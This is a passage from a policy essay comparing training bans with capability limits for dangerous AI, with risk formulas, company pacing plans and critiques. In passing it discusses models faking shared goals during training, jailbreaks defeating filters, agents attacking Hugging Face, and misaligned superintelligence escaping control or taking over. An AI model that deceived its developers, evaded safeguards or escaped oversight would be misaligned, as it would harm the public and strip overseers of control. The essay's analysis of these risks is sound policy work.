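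Barnett and Scher reply that defence will often lose, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker might need only one release, while a vaccine has to reach millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh the two sides. They usually prefer measures that reduce the harm from misuse or punish it afterwards, because these interfere less with ordinary users. They think restrictions on AI abilities are easier to justify when the possible harm is large, other measures work poorly and the restriction can be aimed precisely at misuse. Their test multiplies two ratios, which can be simplified to

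R = (H / B) × (s / f)

H is the total harm from misuse without the restriction, and B is the total benefit from legitimate use. The restriction stops a share s of the misuse and a share f of the legitimate use. It does more good than harm if the harm it prevents divided by the benefit it blocks, R = sH/(fB), is greater than 1.

Suppose misuse of a model would do half as much harm as legitimate use would do good, so H / B is 0.5. A filter that stops 95% of misuse and 0.05% of legitimate use has an R of 0.5 × 1,900, or 950. Preventing the training stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so its R is 0.5, which means it does more harm than good.

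For more dangerous models, both measures can pass this test, and the question is then which one leaves people better off. The filter's net gain is 0.95H − 0.0005B, and the net gain from successful prevention is H − B. Prevention is better when

0.05H > 0.9995B

or when the harm is more than about 20 times the benefit. With a filter that stopped 99% of misuse, the harm would have to be about 100 times the benefit. A large enough harm can therefore outweigh even very good limits.

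### Recognising danger before training

Regulators can forecast a planned model's general ability only roughly, and its particular abilities even less well. Supporters of capability limits conclude that developers should usually train the model, test it and restrict it if necessary.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a narrower form of prevention that would need less forecasting. Only an international project would be allowed to carry out training runs above a compute threshold that are meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. They would need permission first under the stricter version of the proposal, while the looser version would let them go ahead but make it illegal if a large model meaningfully improved the automation of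 AI research.

Forethought concentrates on AI research because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. It also wants governments to encourage AI that would help people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting, analysing policy or finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could do this with grants, prizes and advance promises to buy the results.

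It compares its ban to the law against fraud, which works even though no statute can describe every kind of fraud. Only a few companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so auditors could check each one at regular intervals. The companies would also have less reason to cheat, since they could make large profits from permitted models.

The comparison with fraud is only partly convincing. A court judges fraud after it has happened, often with evidence of what the accused intended, but a dangerous ability can appear in a model without anyone intending it. AI research also depends heavily on programming, and the leading coding models already speed up that research. Forethought's rule could therefore ban the next generation of ordinary coding models if read strictly, or allow the systems it is most meant to stop if read loosely. Forethought acknowledges that others might fine-tune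 a permitted model into a prohibited one. The rule applies only above the compute threshold, so it would also miss a small model for designing pathogens.

### Compliance and concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could not restrict powerful AI to a few organisations for long, because many already know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Concentrating AI this way could also make society more fragile. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

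Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty. They regard an intervention as more "extraordinary" if it comes before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who have done nothing wrong or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes justified, but want governments to meet a higher standard before using them. A worldwide halt would meet the first two descriptions but not necessarily the third, since countries could adopt it by treaty and ordinary legislation.

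MIRI replies that people are wrong to worry about who would own a misaligned superintelligence, because nobody would control it. Barnett and Scher, like the draft agreement, rely on shared control to limit abuse by the enforcers.

The two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that limiting the number of developers may be necessary if superintelligence is coming. They also accept that some policies they favour, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Their main disagreement with MIRI is about what kind of AI to expect.

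### Learning from experience

The internet is the best example of people improving their defences after harm. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and getting better at distributing fixes, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Developers can improve AI filters as software companies improved their products, because each successful attack reveals a weakness.

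Toner explains why this approach suits misuse better than a permanent ban does. The most advanced models are expensive to train, so regulators who focus on the frontier have few companies to watch. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, gets cheaper to achieve every year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

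She would therefore use modest delays to lengthen the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous ability spreads. Governments could spend it on vaccines, protective equipment, screening of DNA orders and better security for power companies. That period may be short. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that widely available models were at most a few months behind the frontier, and a country can't replace the software in all its hospitals in a few months.

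Governments may also waste the time they get. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little to prepare. Better defences need new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a few companies with one order. The lack of political will that holds back a treaty is therefore a problem for this approach too.

A more basic objection is that people can learn only from failures they survive, which is why Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument. People have long experience with criminals who use new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Toner is also pessimistic about a future in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

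### A model that designs pathogens

Suppose developers could build a small, specialised model that designs viruses. It could help a vaccine researcher predict how a virus might change, or help an attacker make a virus spread more easily. It would answer questions but couldn't pursue plans of its own.

A small change can turn a useful AI tool into a dangerous one. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers whose drug-discovery tool, MegaSyn, normally penalised toxic molecules. In 2021 they reversed the penalty, and within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook the tool produced more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn with publicly available data and software. Making and spreading the toxins would still have taken materials and skill.

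The first premise of the argument for prevention fails for such a model, because it won't try to escape and a well-guarded copy on one company's servers could be reasonably safe. If only five developers could build it, capability limits should carry more weight. For drug-discovery tools, Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering access only through a service, blocking highly toxic results, approving exceptions for legitimate researchers and keeping logs for investigators.

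Prevention becomes more attractive if a model has little peaceful use, because people lose little by never training it. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that developers should not build systems intended to cause harm. They add that it may become wise not to develop some systems with good uses if dangerous abilities keep appearing unexpectedly. If there were five developers, a government could monitor compliance with either kind of rule fairly easily.

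With 500 possible developers, both strategies run into trouble. If each developer obeys a rule with an independent probability of 98%, the chance that all n of them obey is

P = 0.98^n

This is about 90% for five developers, 36% for 50 and 0.004% for 500. The result is the same whether the rule bans training the model or publishing its weights. Compute caps wouldn't help, because the model is small. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* likewise concludes that a system based on nuclear inspections is no longer enough for capable models that run on local hardware.

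In that situation, protection would have to come mostly from the defences outside AI that Toner describes. Restrictions on the model would still be worth having if they gave people another year to prepare.

### An agent far more able than people

The first three premises of the argument for prevention are much stronger when the system is a general agent that is much better than the best human experts at research, hacking, persuasion and planning. Its limits have to work against the agent itself as well as against criminals. Testers can't safely recreate the conditions in which it could defeat those limits, and one failure could leave people unable to correct it.

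The possible benefits are also far larger, since such an agent might cure diseases and make people much richer. But a temporary halt would only delay those benefits, while extinction would end them permanently. In the earlier formula, B is therefore the loss caused by the delay, not the whole value of the technology. That loss would be large if the halt lasted for decades, because people would die of diseases that the agent could have cured.

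If only five developers could train the agent, and each needed an enormous number of chips, inspectors would have a few large sites to watch. AI most resembles nuclear weapons in this situation. Prevention should then carry more weight, provided that there is a serious chance the limits would fail and that the countries with the largest developers take part. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that existing institutions can keep such systems under control would say the first condition is not met and favour limits.

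With 500 possible developers, prevention would need far more intrusive monitoring and would probably fail eventually. Limiting capabilities would not solve the problem either, because the outcome would depend on the least careful developer. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity to help. MIRI doubts that any defence would hold for long against an opponent that can prepare many attacks and needs only one to work.

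| System | Five possible developers | 500 possible developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-design model | Mainly capability limits, or prevention if the model has little peaceful use | Mainly defences outside AI, with restrictions to gain time |
| Agent far more able than people | Mainly prevention, if the limits have a serious chance of failing | Prevention is still the safer aim, but neither strategy is likely to hold |

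The number of developers who could train the agent depends partly on timing. The first version might need computing clusters that only a few companies own, and better algorithms would later let many more train it. Governments therefore have the best chance of preventing its training before anyone has built it, when the evidence of danger is also weakest. This gives even people who don't yet want to use an off switch a good reason to prepare one early.

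### Facts that would change the answer

Evidence about how well safeguards carry over to more capable models would matter most for the agent. Developers could predict how a safeguard will perform on their next model, publish the prediction and then test it. The case for limits would become stronger if these predictions were right across several large jumps in ability, and the case for prevention would become stronger if safeguards failed in unpredicted ways with each new generation of models.

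For the pathogen model, the balance between attack and defence matters more. A vaccine that protected against whole families of viruses would reduce the harm an attacker could do, and so reduce the need for either strategy. A cheap machine that let novices make viruses at home would increase both, because it would remove the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

A reliable way to prove what a chip is doing would make prevention more feasible and less intrusive for people doing ordinary work. A training method that needed a hundredth of the chips would make prevention much harder and increase the number of developers whose models needed limits.

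The effect of timelines on this choice is harder to judge. If superintelligence is decades away, researchers can keep improving safeguards and governments can see whether they work. If it is only a year or two away, the safeguards are less likely to be ready, which strengthens the case for stopping. But a treaty and an inspection system also take years to build, so a short timeline would also leave governments less time to arrange a halt.

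## Arguments for combining the two strategies

A government that can't tell which strategy deserves more weight can use both. Supporters of combining them argue that separate safeguards rarely fail together, and that each strategy makes the other work better. Some also want to combine the two in a single rule, called conditional training, which lets a developer train a more capable model only after showing that specified safeguards work.

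### How much a second safeguard helps

Defence in depth is common in industries where one failure can kill many people. BlueDot Impact cites nuclear reactors, which have backup cooling systems and containment vessels, and aviation, where a co-pilot checks the pilot's work. Safety researchers often compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because every slice has holes but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

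Suppose prevention fails 30% of the time and capability limits fail 20% of the time. Both figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either one. If the failures are independent, the chance that both strategies fail is

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

or 6%, which is much lower than the failure rate of either strategy alone.

The result is worse if one cause can defeat both strategies. Suppose such a cause appears in 10% of cases, while the separate failure rates stay at 30% and 20%. In the other 90% of cases, prevention must then fail about 22.2% of the time and limits about 11.1%. The chance that both fail is

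0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 × 0.111 = 0.122

or about 12%, twice as high as before. Once prevention has failed, limits now fail about 41% of the time instead of 20%.

With the same numbers, halving the 11.1% rate would lower the total only from 12.2% to 11.1%. Halving the chance of the shared cause, with the other rates unchanged, would lower it to about 7%. A government with two reasonably good strategies should therefore look first for anything that could defeat both.

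### What could defeat both strategies

An intense race between countries is one likely reason both strategies could fail together. A government that feared losing could leave a treaty on training, and its developers could skip safety tests for the same reason. A war would probably have a similar effect.

A sudden improvement in training methods could also defeat both strategies. A developer might then build a dangerous model with too little compute to trigger a ban, and the model might be more capable than its filters and monitors could handle. Both strategies could fail as well if regulators and developers rely on the same test. If it misses a dangerous ability, the regulator will approve the training run and the developer will choose safeguards that are too weak.

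The shared cause of failure that is hardest to remove is the character of the developers who break the rules. A company that trains a forbidden model in secret is unlikely to hire outside auditors or spend a fifth of its compute on monitoring. Capability limits may therefore work worst on the systems that prevention fails to stop, and an estimate of their effectiveness based on careful companies would be too optimistic.

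Other failures affect only one strategy. Smugglers can get around chip controls, but this doesn't weaken the filters on a law-abiding company's service. A new jailbreak can get past those filters but doesn't help anyone hide a data centre from inspectors. Governments could make the strategies more independent, for example by having different teams set the training thresholds and check the safeguards, using different tests.

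### Shared failures among safety methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine the same problem among methods for training a model to behave well. They begin with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the combined failure rate is still 10%, ten times the rate of a single method that fails 1% of the time.

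They then compare seven real methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train models today. One uses people's ratings of a model's answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
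- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model applies what it learned in training in dangerous ways when it meets new situations.

A company that used all three methods would have much less protection than one would expect from three. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the methods all being additions to the same basic training process.

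Some other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, both are vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations, but their other clear weaknesses differ. But they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained through debate, so it is unknown how well the pair would work in practice.

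Dung and Mai based these comparisons on judgement rather than experiments, and they call them exploratory. Their analysis leaves out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which they consider promising additions because these measures differ so much from training methods. This reasoning supports adding prevention to capability limits.

One of their seven conditions, an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", would weaken prevention too. The tax is whatever must be given up to make a system safe, often performance. Their example of a tax that nobody would accept is a promise to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which is an extreme form of prevention. A society that won't give up performance for better safeguards is unlikely to give up a whole generation of models.

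Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour methods with different weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a government already has limits that fail 20% of the time. If it added a prevention measure that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, the two would fail together 6% of the time. If it instead added one that fails only 20% of the time, but a shared cause made both fail in 10% of cases, they would fail together about 11% of the time.

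### How delay can improve limits

Carlsmith says that developing advanced AI safely depends on making new levels of capability safe, measuring and forecasting the risk, and holding development back when safety requires it. Progress on any of these can make the others easier.

Delay helps with safeguards if researchers use the time well. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these risks. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

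His argument implies that there is a best time to slow down. If developers stop too early, researchers have little to study, and if they stop too late, a model may already be able to defeat its safeguards. Nobody knows how long the useful period between these points will last.

A delay at Anthropic is a small example of what postponing training can achieve. In November 2026 the company disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't indicate how serious the issues were, and the company might have fixed many of them anyway, but better security makes theft of the model weights less likely.

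### How good limits can narrow a ban

Better limits also raise the level of risk at which a regulator should block a training run. In the earlier example, harm of 99 times the benefit gave a cut-off of 1%. If limits prevented 90% of that harm, the ratio would fall from 99 to 9.9, and the cut-off would rise to

1 / (1 + 9.9) = 0.09

or about 9%. Developers could go ahead with every run whose estimated risk was between 1% and 9%.

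A narrower ban would also be easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer projects to check and fewer businesses would have a reason to oppose it. For example, if trusted laboratories could use a virus-design model safely through a well-guarded service, governments could concentrate on preventing the training of systems that might escape human control.

Combining the two strategies works only where the limits are effective. If MIRI is right that no safeguard would contain a misaligned superintelligence, better chatbot filters would not be a reason to let anyone train one. Regulators would need separate evidence that limits work against each kind of danger.

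### Conditional training in company frameworks

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early plan for conditional training, has five steps. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Experts then analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place, and developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

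This plan would interrupt much less work than a permanent compute cap, because a pause would come only after evidence of danger. But the tests can't detect the first dangerous model until someone has built it. The plan could keep other companies from training similar models, but that first model would still need capability limits.

Companies have written related conditions into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold that contributed to the company's first training pause. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

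Anthropic sets target dates for some of its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the automated system with bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

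The two approaches have different weaknesses. A capability threshold applies only if testers notice that a model has reached it. A target date gives staff a definite task even if testers have found nothing alarming. But Anthropic can change its goals, and it keeps an archive of those it has completed or "meaningfully modified". Such a goal is also weaker than a condition for training, unless the company won't start the next training run until it has met the goal.

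Voluntary rules also leave a careful company at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki were among the signatories.

### OpenAI's two principles

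On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules that would apply to every leading developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to preserve human freedom and control while companies continue to build more capable AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal has two principles:

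1. There should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
2. Before going past each capability threshold, developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards.

The limits are a form of prevention, since nobody could build a system that exceeds them. Training would also be conditional on the required safeguards, and better safeguards would allow more capable systems. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

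Measuring AI against people makes the limit harder to define. If doctors or programmers become more capable by using AI, that could justify a higher limit. The rule would have to specify whether it compares a model with people working alone or with people using the best tools.

The most obvious objection is that the proposal contains no limit. Constantin points out that it also names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

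In OpenAI's defence, one company shouldn't choose a limit for the whole world, and OpenAI might choose one that suits its own models. According to the post, society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The company argues for shared rules because careful developers would otherwise fall behind, and says its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

That explains why the first limit is missing, but the proposal can't be enforced until somebody sets a figure, because every developer can claim to be below the limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Outsiders could test that commitment much more easily if OpenAI named a result that would make it stop.

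### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

Amodei's plan is more specific about who would enforce the rules. In his September essay, he gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

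He proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has since begun to do. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as the two sides could verify compliance.

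Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law. It would include risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

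Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, a rule that would put conditional training into law.

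Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model for AI research. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially. The wait restricts the use of a finished model in order to slow the training of the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times sees the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

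Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is closer to prevention, though only for a few weeks. The company moved the start from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is still unsatisfactory in January. The start of training therefore depends on safeguards, although Anthropic itself decides whether they are good enough.

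### Whether the delays are long enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait so short that he struggles to find words for it. He supposes that AI will need six more generations to escape human control once it begins to improve itself, and that no progress happens during each wait. Anthropic's promise would then gain people

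6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. He compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

Häggström's assumptions are generous to Anthropic, because its researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this using a model from the AI Futures Project of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Since the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one, the wait slows research much less than a complete stop would.

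The table gives estimates for several proposals. The figures for superintelligence are from Gould and Bostock, the last row is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the rest are from Lifland.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days, probably a slight underestimate |
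| Waiting 14 days after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60–90 days after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting 60 days after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Moving compute away from research on capabilities, with a 15% cap | The period when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

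The rows aren't fully comparable, because they measure delays to different events. The AI Futures Project published or supplied the modelling for nearly all of these figures, so a mistake in its assumptions could affect most of the table. The exact numbers are very uncertain, but the general result is easier to accept, since a company that stops one activity and continues the rest of its research should lose less time than the stop lasts.

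Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of how far the delay could set Anthropic back, but a poor measure of safety, which depends on how much later dangerous capabilities arrive across the whole industry. Amodei's own aim was to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and a compulsory 60-day wait about a third.

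Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic can answer that its rivals would continue without it, and that it would lose influence over their safety practices. This assumes that Anthropic's influence reduces the danger by more than its own research adds to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this, arguing that a company that tries to lead on both safety and capability encourages others to race on both.

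The short wait may still be useful as a rehearsal for a longer one. Lifland calls its effect "non-negligible" and thinks companies would gain practice with this way of slowing down. During the 14 days, Anthropic can learn which teams ask for exceptions and whether evaluators can verify that nobody is using the new model for forbidden research. A government that later imposed a 90-day wait would need to know both.

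Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win. He expects it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. On this view, a domestic law can gain some time for negotiations but can't replace them.

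### False security from weak safeguards

A weak safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose capability limits alone fail 20% of the time, and a government adds a poor licensing system that stops only one dangerous training run in ten. The combined failure rate falls slightly, to

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Now suppose licensed developers become less careful, and their limits start to fail 30% of the time. The combined rate rises to 27%, so people would have been safer without the licensing system.

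Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks rules based on safety cases could let companies carry on much as before, but with official approval. A safety case is a company's argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it dealt with their concerns. In Westover's view, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue.

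He also worries that such rules would act too late. He compares them to planning to brake near the edge of a cliff, which is unwise even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A rule that only blocks deployment also wouldn't stop someone from stealing a company's training methods and using them elsewhere.

Amodei's version answers part of this criticism. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, and its risk assessments include security. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A company could not then rely on a licence to protect it in court, so it would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards.

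The lack of convincing safety cases is harder to answer, and its effect depends on whether the developer or the government has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that a model is safe before training it, and nobody knows how to do this, the rule works like a ban. If the government must show that the risk is unacceptable before it can stop the training, the same lack of knowledge lets the developer continue. Amodei's proposal contains some of both, because the government could block an unacceptable risk and could also require safety improvements at certain thresholds, so a great deal would depend on the wording of the law.

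Testing each safeguard separately would also reduce the risk of a false sense of security. Testers could attack a model's filters with its account checks switched off, or ask inspectors to find a hidden training run without the company's help. A safeguard that works only when another one is working should not count as a separate layer.

### Competition for money and political attention

Governments and companies also have limited resources, and a weak attempt at both strategies could be worse than a serious attempt at one. If the failures are independent, halving either failure rate halves the combined risk. The next dollar should therefore go to the strategy whose failure rate it would reduce by the larger proportion, even if nearly all spending goes to one strategy for a while. BlueDot Impact says the debate should be about how strong each layer of protection should be.

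Much of the money for the two strategies would come from different sources. Governments would pay for most treaty inspections and intelligence work, while companies pay for filters and monitoring. The strategies also need different people, since a treaty negotiator can't easily do the job of an engineer who builds monitoring software. The strategies compete more for the few experts who can design tests for advanced models, because regulators and companies both want to hire them.

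A proposal by Larsen and Dean could support both strategies with the same resources. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and companies would then move compute away from making models more capable. In one example, the share spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. The share for research on other subjects, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, and so does the share for safeguard filters. Most of the rest goes to serving customers, so the company could still earn money from existing models.

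Larsen and Dean don't think the resulting delay of about a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a longer-lasting system in place. Their plan also depends on auditors distinguishing capabilities research from other work, which may be difficult when the same coding experiment could improve a product, a safety monitor and the next model.

Political attention is scarcer than money, and legislators who pass one AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Companies could also support a mild law, hoping to avoid a strict one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that nobody has worked out what "pacing" would mean or how to enforce it. Supporters can therefore claim benefits that a law would not produce, while opponents attack measures that nobody wants. He expects policymakers to eventually try to slow AI down anyway, perhaps after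 more incidents, and to choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

This is a reason to draft detailed rules before there is enough support to pass them. A mild law could also make a stricter one easier if it created the right institutions. Auditors with access to training records could check a company's safeguards this year and enforce a limit on its training runs later. A law that required only a published safety plan would give the next government little to build on.
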